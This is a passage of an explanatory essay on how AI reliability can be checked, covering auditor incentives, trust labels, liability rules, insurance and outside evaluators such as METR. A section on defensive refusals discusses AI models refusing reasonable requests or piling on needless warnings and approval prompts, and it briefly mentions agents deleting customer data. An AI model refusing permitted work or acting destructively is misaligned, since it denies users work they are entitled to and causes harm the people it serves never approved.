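Factories in Gujarat, India, had a similar influence over their auditors. The state required many factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which some of the plants lost this control.

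The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system. This system randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants, also chosen at random. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (dust and soot in the smoke), while the true share was 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

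Accurate reports presumably led plants to pollute less because the regulator could act on them. Without the threat of enforcement, better audits might have improved only the records. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements. It shows that the same kind of audit can be mostly false or mostly true depending on who hires the auditor and whether anyone checks the work.

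The researchers presented the findings to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

AI companies usually choose and pay their outside testers too, as Anthropic did with the two firms that tested its automated check. Readers cannot tell from the published results whether the testers would have been as willing to report unfavorable ones. The results may still be accurate, as some of the audits in Gujarat were.

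Tests of AI systems are easier to repeat than tests of chimneys, because smoke changes from day to day, while a second auditor can give the same version of a model the same questions as long as the company keeps that version available. The results are harder to grade, though, because particulates have a unit of measurement, while two lawyers may disagree about whether a piece of legal advice is wrong.

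### Labels on AI systems

Several research groups have tested whether a seal makes people trust an AI system more. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) asked 302 people in Switzerland how much they would trust AI systems in situations such as medical diagnosis, hiring and route planning. Participants then learned about an existing label for digital services and rated the same systems again as if the systems had earned it.

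On a scale from 0 to 100, trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones. No group of participants rated their trust twice without hearing about a label, so some of the increase may have come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) found across three experiments that labels raised people's trust in an AI system and their intention to use it. The first experiment showed the label to only some participants. Labels that listed the principles behind them had stronger effects than plain ones. Seeing a labelled system also made people trust unlabelled systems less.

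That side effect is reasonable if the label is informative, because someone who thinks better of a system for having a label should think somewhat worse of one that could have had it and doesn't. But if careless companies get the label as easily as careful ones, the side effect only harms companies that didn't pay for the label. They may then buy it to avoid that harm, which would make the label more common without making any system better.

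Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found in the experiments for *In seal we trust?* that seals generally did not change trust in AI systems, although they raised it among people who trusted the issuing institution. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 16 practitioners, also found that the issuer's credibility was one of the main influences on trust in a label. One practitioner called the label consumer-friendly, "if what it says is true".

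Labels may also have more effect on people who start with moderate doubts than on people who already trust a system. The larger increase for high-stakes uses in the Swiss study fits this idea. However, people who start near the top of a rating scale have less room to move up, so the scale could explain part of the pattern.

Formal verification is a different kind of assurance. It uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a certain property for every possible input, while ordinary testing covers only the inputs someone has tried. For a program that invests people's savings, one could try to prove that it never recommends a risky portfolio to a customer who has asked for a safe one, but such a proof would not show that the investments will make money.

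Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. A quarter had a human adviser. The others had an AI adviser with no assurance, with a certificate from TÜV (a German inspection company best known for checking cars), or with a formal proof that it worked correctly.

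| AI adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment | Feeling of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 | 2.95 |
| Certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 | 3.16 |
| Formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 | 3.30 |

Neither investment nor stated trust differed reliably with verification. Median investment was €15,000 higher with the verified adviser than with no assurance, but individual investments varied so much that a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. The paper's title raises the possibility that verification is irrelevant to trust but decisive for investment, and the results don't support the part about investment.

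The descriptions may have weakened the effect. Participants with the certified adviser read that certification did not ensure that the adviser functioned correctly, and those with the verified adviser read that the proof did not ensure that the adviser followed appropriate standards and processes. Participants who took these statements seriously had good reason not to trust the adviser much more. Real sellers seldom disclose the limits of their certificates so plainly.

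The only clear effect was that people felt they understood the verified adviser better, even though they had learned that a proof existed and not how the adviser chose investments. An assurance can therefore make a system seem more familiar without explaining how it works.

Participants finally learned that their adviser had either earned 10% a year for five years or lost 3% a year. Learning the outcome changed their trust far more than any assurance had. The researchers had assigned the outcomes at random, and even a real result from a single investment would be weak evidence of an adviser's skill, since markets rise and fall for other reasons.

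The wording of a label can lead people to attribute qualities to an AI that no auditor has checked. Dorsch and Deroy (2024) ran an experiment with 478 people on labelling AI in cars, describing the technology as "trustworthy" to some participants and "reliable" to others. General trust did not differ between the groups, but the word "trustworthy" made people more likely to see the AI as well-meaning and easy to use.

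### Labels and actual reliability

Most of these experiments described imaginary systems, so participants had no correct or incorrect outputs to tell apart. The 2026 experiment summarised in OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* is an exception. In it, 644 people worked with an AI that identified bacterial infestations, and the researchers varied both its reliability and whether it was certified.

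Before using the AI, people trusted the certified version more (3.53 versus 3.19) and intended to be slightly less watchful with it. Afterwards, their trust depended mainly on how reliable it had been. Certification had set expectations high, so an unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified.

This result is encouraging for tasks in which users can notice errors, because an undeserved seal misleads them only for a while. It is less encouraging for credence goods, where buyers rely mostly on their first impression and may never learn that it was wrong.

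Certification also led people to follow the unreliable system's correct advice more often. That is a benefit, but how well they discriminated between correct and wrong advice also depends on how often they followed the wrong advice.

### When few buyers can read the certificate

Even a truthful certificate may fail to improve a market. *AI as a Credence Good* models two firms that each choose between a low-quality AI and a high-quality one, which makes fewer harmful errors but is slower and costs more. A firm that chooses the high-quality AI can pay for a credible certificate, but only some users can interpret it.

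In a simplified example with invented numbers, the better model saves each of 100 users 8 by avoiding errors but costs 3 more per user to run. Giving it to everyone would therefore be worth 500 in total. A certificate costs the firm 100.

Users who understand the certificate will pay up to 8 extra for the better model, and the others will pay nothing extra. If a share *r* of users understand it, the firm can earn at most

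100 × *r* × (8 − 3) − 100 = 500*r* − 100.

This is positive only if more than 20% of users understand the certificate. If only 10% do, the firm loses 50, so both firms sell the worse model. *AI as a Credence Good* calls this a quality trap, in which the market settles on low quality even though society would be better off with at least one high-quality provider.

The model also compares three policies, which change different parts of the calculation.

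Standardised certification increases *r*, the share of users who understand the certificate. If a common format raised *r* from 10% to 30%, the firm would earn 50 and offer the better model. But only that 30% of users would buy it, while the other 70% would continue to buy the worse one.

A minimum standard removes the worse model from the market, so users get better quality whether or not they can understand a certificate. However, it applies the same requirement to users with different needs. Suppose another 60 people use the AI to write party invitations, and errors cost each of them only 1. The standard makes each of them pay 3 more for a benefit of 1, a total loss of 120. Enforcing the standard also requires testing every model.

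Liability makes low quality more expensive for the firm. If a firm expects to pay for half of the extra harm, the worse model saves it 3 per user but costs it 4, so it switches to the better one even if nobody can read a certificate. If it expects to pay for only a quarter, the worse model costs it 2 and remains cheaper. In this analysis, liability can therefore shrink the range of conditions in which the market settles on low quality, but it doesn't always do so.

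The policies cannot simply replace one another, because people who ignore labels won't benefit from a clearer one, and a liability rule does little about harm that nobody can trace to the firm.

The model assumes that certificates are always truthful, which was far from true of TRUSTe's. If a bad firm can buy the same certificate, getting more people to respond to it makes matters worse. Making labels easier to read is therefore good policy only once the checks behind them work.

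### Certifying the company or the product

Certificates also differ in what the certifier examines. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the way an organisation runs its AI work, including its policies, procedures for assessing risks and the people responsible for them.

A certificate under this standard shows that a company has such a system and reviews it, but not how often the company's models give wrong answers. The security blog SimeonOnSecurity compares the standard with ISO 27001, an older one for managing information security, and notes that attackers still break into companies with ISO 27001 certification.

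An auditor who asked only whether OpenAI had a release procedure and whether staff followed it might well have been satisfied with the release of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. The auditor would have had to ask what the tests left out, or test the model, to notice that there was no test for flattery.

The label in the Swiss study mixes the two approaches. Its 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. But its example of "reliability" is that the provider does what is needed to keep the service running. A chatbot could meet that criterion and still give wrong answers. One person whom Scharowski and colleagues interviewed wanted a criterion for how often the AI was right. Others feared that a label without accuracy figures could lead to blind trust.

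People also misunderstood parts of the label that did cover their concerns. The security criteria matched what 11 of the 12 interviewees had expected, but the criteria for "fair user interaction" matched what only two had expected. As with TRUSTe, users may be wrong about what the auditor has checked.

Certifying reliability directly takes a lot of expert time. If an expert needs five minutes to grade each answer, the 30,000 tests needed to rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000 would take 2,500 hours. If the company changes the model a few weeks later, the certifier would have to repeat at least some of the tests. The Swiss label lasts three years and requires two audits in that time. That schedule may suit a data protection policy better than a model that changes every few months.

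An audit of a company's procedures stays valid longer and covers all the company's products, so it can be good value even though it measures reliability only indirectly. A company that records failures and makes someone responsible for fixing them will probably fix more of them. A certificate based on such an audit could also be informative, as BBBOnline's seal is, if careless companies find it harder to get.

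Edelman's method could help show whether AI systems from certified companies are more reliable. Researchers would give the same tasks to systems from certified and uncertified companies, without telling the companies, and compare how often the systems fail. If the certified companies' systems failed just as often, the certificate would give customers no reason to rely on them more.

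## Liability and insurance

A certificate protects only customers who see and understand it. Liability can also protect customers who know nothing about a product, because it makes the seller pay when the product fails. It worked very well in Dulleck and colleagues' experiment with students, but there the software prevented sellers from leaving a problem unsolved. In real markets, liability only obliges sellers to pay for harm, and they can often avoid paying.

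### The chance of having to pay

Before a seller pays for any harm, the victim has to notice it, trace it to the product, bring a claim and collect the money. A seller who cares only about profit will take a precaution if

(*h* − *h*′) × *a* × *D* > *c*.

Here *h* is the probability of harm without the precaution and *h*′ the probability with it. The chance that the seller has to pay for the harm is *a*, the damages are *D*, and the precaution costs the seller *c*.

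Suppose a company sells an AI legal adviser to small businesses. One customer in 1,000 gets a wrong answer that costs them $20,000, and extra testing would halve that rate for $4 per customer. The testing would prevent an average of 0.0005 × $20,000 = $10 of harm per customer, so it is worth doing.

Suppose that half of the victims notice the error, half of those trace it to the AI adviser, a fifth of those sue, and four fifths of those who sue collect. The company then pays for 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 4% of the harm. Testing would cost it $4 per customer and save it 40 cents in damages, so it doesn't test. It would test only if it had to pay for more than 40% of the harm.

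In principle, courts could make up for the missing claims by awarding higher damages. If only one victim in 25 collects, that victim would have to receive 25 times the loss, or $500,000, for the company to bear the full cost of its errors. But a small company may not have the money, and a court that blamed the wrong company would harm that company enormously.

With credence goods, *a* is probably low. An applicant whom hiring software wrongly rejects may never learn of the mistake. A shop owner who discovers a security hole may not be able to show that the coding agent left it there. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* describes disputes over who caused a loss among the companies that built the model, supplied its data, integrated it into a product and used it.

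An agent's log could help establish liability even if it does little to help customers judge the agent's work. If separate software recorded each action, the shop owner's lawyer could find out which one created the hole. That would raise *a* and give the company more reason to prevent such holes.

### Defensive medicine

Liability can also lead to too much care, because *c* includes only the seller's own costs. For example, a $500 scan that prevents $100,000 of harm in one patient out of 10,000 is wasteful, because it prevents an average of only $10 of harm per patient. But if a health insurer pays for the scan, it costs the doctor almost nothing, and even a small risk of a lawsuit is reason enough to order it. Such overtreatment is called defensive medicine.

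The extent of defensive medicine is hard to measure because there are few places where some patients can sue and similar patients cannot. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found one in the American military's health system. Active-duty soldiers cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but their relatives and retired soldiers can, and so can anyone the system sends to a civilian hospital.

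The researchers compared the care soldiers received in hospitals on bases, where they couldn't sue, with the care they received off bases, where they could. They then made the same comparison for patients who could sue in both places. If care on bases were 8% cheaper for soldiers and 3% cheaper for the other patients, for example, the difference of 5 percentage points would be the estimated effect of not being able to sue. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved many soldiers to hospitals they could sue.

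NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) describes a study of records covering nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. Using both of the study's methods, researchers found that patients who could not sue received about 5% less care. These patients had 22% less diagnostic testing, and the study found no evidence that they were more likely to die or return to hospital.

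The results may not apply to all doctors. Military doctors are more likely to have a fixed salary, so they may gain less from ordering tests, and soldiers are healthier than most patients. The researchers also describe their evidence as suggestive. Still, the design is much stronger than asking doctors about their motives or comparing states before and after a change in the law, since lawmakers may change the law in response to how doctors behave.

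Surveys make the problem look much larger. In *Defensive Medicine in Israel* (Asher, Greenberg-Dotan and colleagues, 2012), 60% of the 889 specialists surveyed said they practised defensive medicine. *Practice of defensive medicine among surgeons in Ethiopia* reports estimates from different countries ranging from 6.7% to 99.8%, which suggests that researchers are not all measuring the same thing. Also, a doctor who orders just one unnecessary scan a year can truthfully report practising defensive medicine.

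Other estimates are smaller than 5%. The US Congressional Budget Office projected in 2009 that a package of aggressive limits on lawsuits would cut costs by 0.3%, RevCycleIntelligence reports. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the package would have limited lawsuits while the military rule abolishes them. The military study's researchers said in an interview that defensive medicine is real but has a limited effect on American health spending (*Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*).

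The military study is also a problem for supporters of liability. If patients who can sue get more tests but no better health outcomes, the threat of a lawsuit has made their care more expensive without making it detectably safer.

### Defensive warnings, refusals and prompts

*Internal Medicine Residents and the Practice of Defensive Medicine* describes two kinds of defensive medicine. Some doctors order unnecessary tests for low-risk patients, and some avoid high-risk patients altogether. AI companies could behave similarly by adding needless warnings and approval prompts, or by making their models refuse reasonable requests.

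A warning or prompt costs a company almost nothing to add, but it takes up users' time and attention. If a million people each see a five-second prompt 20 times a day, together they spend about 28,000 hours a day on it. The company has to pay for thorough testing itself, so a company worried about lawsuits may add too many prompts and still do too little testing.

There is little evidence that fear of lawsuits leads AI companies to add transparency features. Nobody seems to have compared AI products that customers can sue over with similar products that they can't. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its permission prompts, which suggests that many prompts are unnecessary, but not that Anthropic added them for legal protection. Anthropic has since made an automated check the default for many customers, so commercial pressure can also lead companies to remove prompts.

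Motives are hard to separate in medicine as well. A review of European research, cited in the Ethiopian study, found that doctors also practised defensively because they feared bad publicity, dissatisfied patients or missing a serious illness. A chatbot's maker may have it refuse medical questions for any of these reasons, in which case changing liability law would remove only some of the refusals.

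### Developer or operator

When an expert relies on an AI system and harms a client, the law could make either the expert or the system's developer pay. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare the two rules and refers to the expert as the "operator."

The operator, say a surgeon, chooses between a safe option worth 0 to her and a risky one worth 4. In 30% of cases, the risky option does 20 of harm to someone else and 4 to the surgeon's reputation. (These values come from one of the paper's examples.) An AI system recommends one of the options. Its advice is right unless it hallucinates, in which case it is no better than a coin toss. The surgeon can check the advice, which lowers her payoff by 0.2 and exposes 80% of hallucinations.

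Suppose the AI hallucinates 40% of the time. It recommends the risky option in 62 of 100 cases, and six end in harm. A surgeon who has to pay for the harm gains 62 × 4 − 6 × 24 = 104 if she follows this advice without checking. If she checks it, she goes ahead in only 46 cases, of which an average of 1.2 end in harm. She then gains 46 × 4 − 1.2 × 24 − 12.4 = 142.8, so she checks.

If the developer pays for the harm, each bad outcome reduces her payoff by only the 4 in reputation. She then gains 224 if she doesn't check and about 167 if she does, so she doesn't check.

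But the developer now has a reason to improve the system. It has none if the operator pays, because customers cannot see the improvement before they buy and won't pay more for it. The table shows the consequences for 100 cases, using the paper's example of what improvements cost. The net benefit accounts for all harm, checking and spending on improvements.

| Initial hallucination rate | Who pays for harm | Rate after improvements | Does the operator check? | Cases of harm | Net benefit |
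|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Operator | 40% | Yes | 1.2 | 143 |
| 40% | Developer | 28% | No | 4.2 | 138 |
| 20% | Operator | 20% | Yes | 0.6 | 204 |
| 20% | Developer | 11% | No | 1.6 | 219 |

With these numbers, operator liability is slightly better for the less reliable system and developer liability for the more reliable one, with the switch at a hallucination rate of about 35%. More generally, De Chiara and colleagues prove that operator liability can be the better rule only if it leads operators to check the AI's advice. Once the technology is good enough, developer liability is always better.

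Developer liability leads to more harm in both halves of the table. It is still the better rule in the second half because nobody spends money on checking and operators no longer discard advice that was right by luck. Someone who thinks the figure of 20 understates the harm would prefer a different rule.

The result also depends on how well people check. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If the surgeon caught only that share of hallucinations, checking would not be worthwhile for her at a hallucination rate of 40%, even if she had to pay for all harm. The net benefit of operator liability would fall from 143 to 104, below the 138 from developer liability.

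In this model, operator liability would give the best possible outcome if customers could see how accurate the system was. Operators would check whenever it was worthwhile, and developers could charge more for a better system. Trustworthy accuracy figures would therefore affect who should be liable, as well as which product people buy.

### Checks that shift the blame

A compromise is to make the operator pay unless she checked the AI's advice, in which case the developer pays. De Chiara and colleagues find that this leads to too much checking, some of it only for legal protection.

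In some low-risk work, an operator would follow the AI's advice even if she checked it and found a problem. If following the advice has a 1% chance of causing harm of 1,000, she expects to pay 10 without checking. Suppose the developer becomes liable if she checks and finds nothing wrong, but she remains liable if she finds a problem and goes ahead. A thorough check that exposes 90% of hallucinations then reduces her expected payment by only 1, while a superficial check that exposes 10% reduces it by 9. If each check costs 2, only the superficial one saves her money.

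A liability rule that rewards operators for checking can also reward careless checking. To avoid this, a court would have to determine how carefully the operator checked, which is difficult and expensive.

Approval prompts can shift blame from the developer to the user. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the person closest to the failure takes the blame, which protects the technology and its maker.

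The best-known example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Prosecutors did not charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had assigned her to watch a car that rarely required her to intervene, and people do that job badly. Uber did bear some of the cost, through a settlement with the victim's family.

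When someone clicks "approve" on an agent's command, the click creates a record that they agreed to the action, even if the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. A company that knows its customers approve most dangerous commands has little reason to expect the prompts to prevent much harm, but the records may still help its legal defense.

Contracts often leave the risk with customers. AI vendors typically limit their liability to 12 months of fees and don't guarantee how well the product will perform, according to a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, summarised in Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by an AI agent with the client.

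Capping a vendor's liability at one year's fees can remove most of its reason to be careful. Suppose a customer pays $5,000 a year for an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying data worth $1 million. A precaution that removed the risk would be worth $1,000 to the customer but would save the vendor at most $5 in expected damages.

Vendors accept some risks. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if copyright holders sue them over material its AI produced. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such promises attract customers and commit the company to preventing the problem. Copyright holders have good reason to notice copying and sue over it, so customers probably worry more about this risk than about errors they may never discover.

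Holding the customer responsible for damage an agent causes can be fair, because the customer decides whether the agent gets access to a live database and whether a backup exists, and the vendor may know nothing about either. The case is weaker for blaming an employee who clicked to approve the agent's action but chose neither the agent nor its permissions.

### The law in Europe and the United States

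The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member countries to write it into their laws. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer.

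The directive addresses some of the reasons victims fail to collect compensation. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult. Companies cannot exclude or limit this liability by contract.

But the directive covers only certain kinds of harm, mainly injury, damage to private property and loss of data not used for work. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic tool could claim under it. A shop owner who loses a week of sales because a checkout page breaks, or a company whose AI agent deletes its customer records, would have to rely on contracts or national law instead.

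A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault for a wider range of harm. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that incidents involving AI agents, some of them during testing, have since led to new calls for such a law. Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring the rules back. A Green member argued that "if a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

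The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so courts mostly apply older rules. According to Gallagher Re, courts generally treat AI as a tool and hold the organisation that uses it responsible for the output. In 2023, for example, a New York judge fined lawyers who had filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. De Chiara and colleagues say it is unclear whether Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, also protects the makers of AI models.

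Two cases have gone further towards holding developers responsible. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled that the family of a teenager who had used a Character.AI chatbot and died by suicide could bring product liability claims over the app's design. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. In 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that a rejected job applicant could sue Workday, which makes hiring software, for discrimination on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers that used the software.

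These early rulings let the cases continue, but neither established that the developer had to pay. The Workday ruling is notable because rejected applicants rarely know why an employer turned them down. This applicant had applied for more than 100 jobs through the software, so he could point to a pattern that someone with one rejection would not see.

The AI LEAD Act, which two US senators introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but it leaves courts to decide how to divide responsibility between the developer and the user.

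### What insurers exclude and offer

Companies can insure against liability, but many insurers are reluctant to cover AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add three standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. Verisk, a company that writes model contracts for the industry, drafted them. The insurer Berkley has a much broader "absolute" exclusion that applies to almost any use or development of AI, including failure to notice that someone else's content came from an AI.

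In July, it was still unclear how many insurers would adopt the AI exclusions (Insurance Journal, 2026). Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most business customers had not checked whether they were still covered.

Many businesses may overestimate their insurance coverage. In a six-country survey by the Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research group, more than 60% of medium and large firms believed their existing policies covered risks from generative AI. Some of them may be right, because a policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover those risks.

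Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies instead of excluding AI. But these policies usually cover only losses from a security breach. If a company gives an agent access to its network and the agent exposes private data, there may be no unauthorised access, so the insurer may refuse to pay.

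Specialised policies fill some of the gaps. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has sold a policy that backs the performance guarantees AI companies give their customers. Armilla, which launched its liability cover in 2025, requires continuing assessments of the model's quality. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) ties cover of up to $50 million to an audit. The start-up Harbor plans to monitor its clients' agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

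In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the 461 combinations where they could identify a position, 53% were claims to cover the threat, 20% were exclusions and the rest were unclear. Eight products were said to cover hallucinations. The researchers relied mostly on marketing material and other public documents, so they warn that the contracts probably cover less.

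### Whether insurers can price reliability

Insurance can weaken the incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays the damages. An insured company will take a precaution only if its insurer requires it or lowers the premium by more than the precaution costs. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) proposes that insurers monitor AI legal advice services, whose users can rarely judge the quality of the advice, and charge the less reliable services higher premiums.

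An insurer has a better reason to be strict than TRUSTe had, because the insurer has to pay the claims if it insures a bad AI system. The Geneva Association expects that insurers may require audits, third-party certificates, reports of problems and limits on how clients use AI.

But insurers care only about harm that leads to claims. In the legal adviser example, testing prevents $10 of harm per customer but saves the company only 40 cents in damages. An insurer would therefore lower the premium by only about 40 cents per customer if the company tested, and the company still wouldn't test. Insurance can pass on the incentives that liability creates, but it can't correct for harm that victims never notice.

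To set such premiums, insurers also have to tell reliable systems from unreliable ones, and they have little information for doing so. The Geneva Association cites a lack of data on past losses and the difficulty of checking how clients manage their AI. Firms that have already had serious AI failures are more eager to buy insurance. An insurer that charges everyone the same may therefore attract the riskiest customers, much as a certifier with weak checks attracts bad sellers.

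Lawsuits over AI are multiplying, but few show how often AI systems give wrong answers. Gallagher Re counted more than 700 American lawsuits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025, and the two largest categories it reported were patents and copyright. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement concerned the text it had used for training, and Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) describes it as the largest copyright settlement ever. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that only use AI barely appear.

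That may mean these businesses cause little harm, or that their victims don't notice it or don't sue. An insurer can't tell which from claims data alone.

Insurers could test AI systems instead of waiting for claims. Munich Re's guarantees suit tasks with measurable performance. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes using an agent's observed behaviour, where it works and what its customers could lose to estimate losses. Such estimates require reliable logs and may not predict rare disasters.

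AI losses are also hard to insure because many companies use the same few models. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all the clients use one model that either works for everyone or fails for everyone, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers losses spreading across many insured companies in this way.

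Governments could require AI companies to buy insurance, as many require drivers to. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a broad requirement could backfire. Insurers competing for customers and data in a new market would set premiums too low, make little effort to assess each system, and wait to see what claims came in. Victims would be more likely to receive compensation, but buyers could learn little from the premiums about which systems were reliable.

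## Who could check AI systems, and under what rules

Insurers have a reason to test AI systems, but only for harm that leads to an insurance claim. Buyers who want to know how often a system fails need a *verification institution*, a body with the rules and funding to check claims about reliability on behalf of people who can't. Several organisations already do part of this, but so far the best known mostly study whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, rather than how often it gives wrong answers or whether users notice.

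### Five questions about a checker

The value of a checker's findings depends on who pays for them, who picks the checker and the test cases, how much the checker can see, whether it learns what happened to real users, and what follows a bad result.

The Gujarat experiment showed why it matters how checkers are chosen and paid. A company that knows the test questions in advance can prepare for them. Real outcomes also matter, because a tester may grade a legal answer as sound and never learn that the client lost the case.

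| Checker | Who pays | Who chooses the checker and the tests | Access | Sees real outcomes? | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Developer | Developer | Complete | Some, through logs and complaints | Developer decides |
| Private testers | Often the developer | Developer picks the tester, and the two agree on the tests | What the contract allows | Rarely | Developer decides, but the tester may publish |
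| UK and US government institutes | Taxpayers | The institute | What the developer offers | Rarely | The institute tells the developer |
| EU internal control | Developer | Developer, following legal requirements | Complete | Some, through monitoring after the sale | Developer must fix the system before selling it |
| EU notified body | Developer | Developer picks from an approved list | Documents, data and sometimes the model | Little | No certificate and no sale |
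| Incident register | Taxpayers or donors | Nobody; it depends on who reports | Reports only | Yes, if someone reports them | Depends on the law |

Internal control under EU law is a form of self-assessment, like the tests that developers run on their own initiative.

### Developers and the testers they invite

Developers know their systems best and can fix the problems they find, but outsiders often can't interpret the results of developers' tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined how companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Automatically graded quizzes made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI considers these the only tests whose published results have a clear meaning, because readers can at least look at sample questions.

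An outside review can show how well a developer's evidence supports its conclusions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that Anthropic's models would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show it.

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. In September 2026, its chief executive Dario Amodei promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside an AI company with about the same access as its employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people.

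One of the first assessments made with such access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

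Anthropic said, plausibly, that it wanted to leave out details that could help other developers. But an evaluation can also be a credence good, meaning that its users can't verify its quality. Readers who can't see the evidence have to trust METR much as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic.

METR does publish disagreements with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Earlier that year, METR (2026) looked at five redactions in another Anthropic report and judged that publishing those passages would not have told the public much more.

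*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in public is some evidence that these ties don't compromise its independence. A stronger objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, so METR could lose access if it became too inconvenient.

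Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture for embedded evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic concedes in the announcement that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way of funding them. Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

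Accenture may have another conflict of interest besides payment. It also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it may gain if they trust AI more.

Deep access also creates a security risk, because every evaluator that holds a company's secrets is another place someone could steal them from. Attackers stole a key to METR's account for publicly available models in March 2026 and probed its systems in May. METR (2026) believes they reached nothing sensitive.

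### Government institutes

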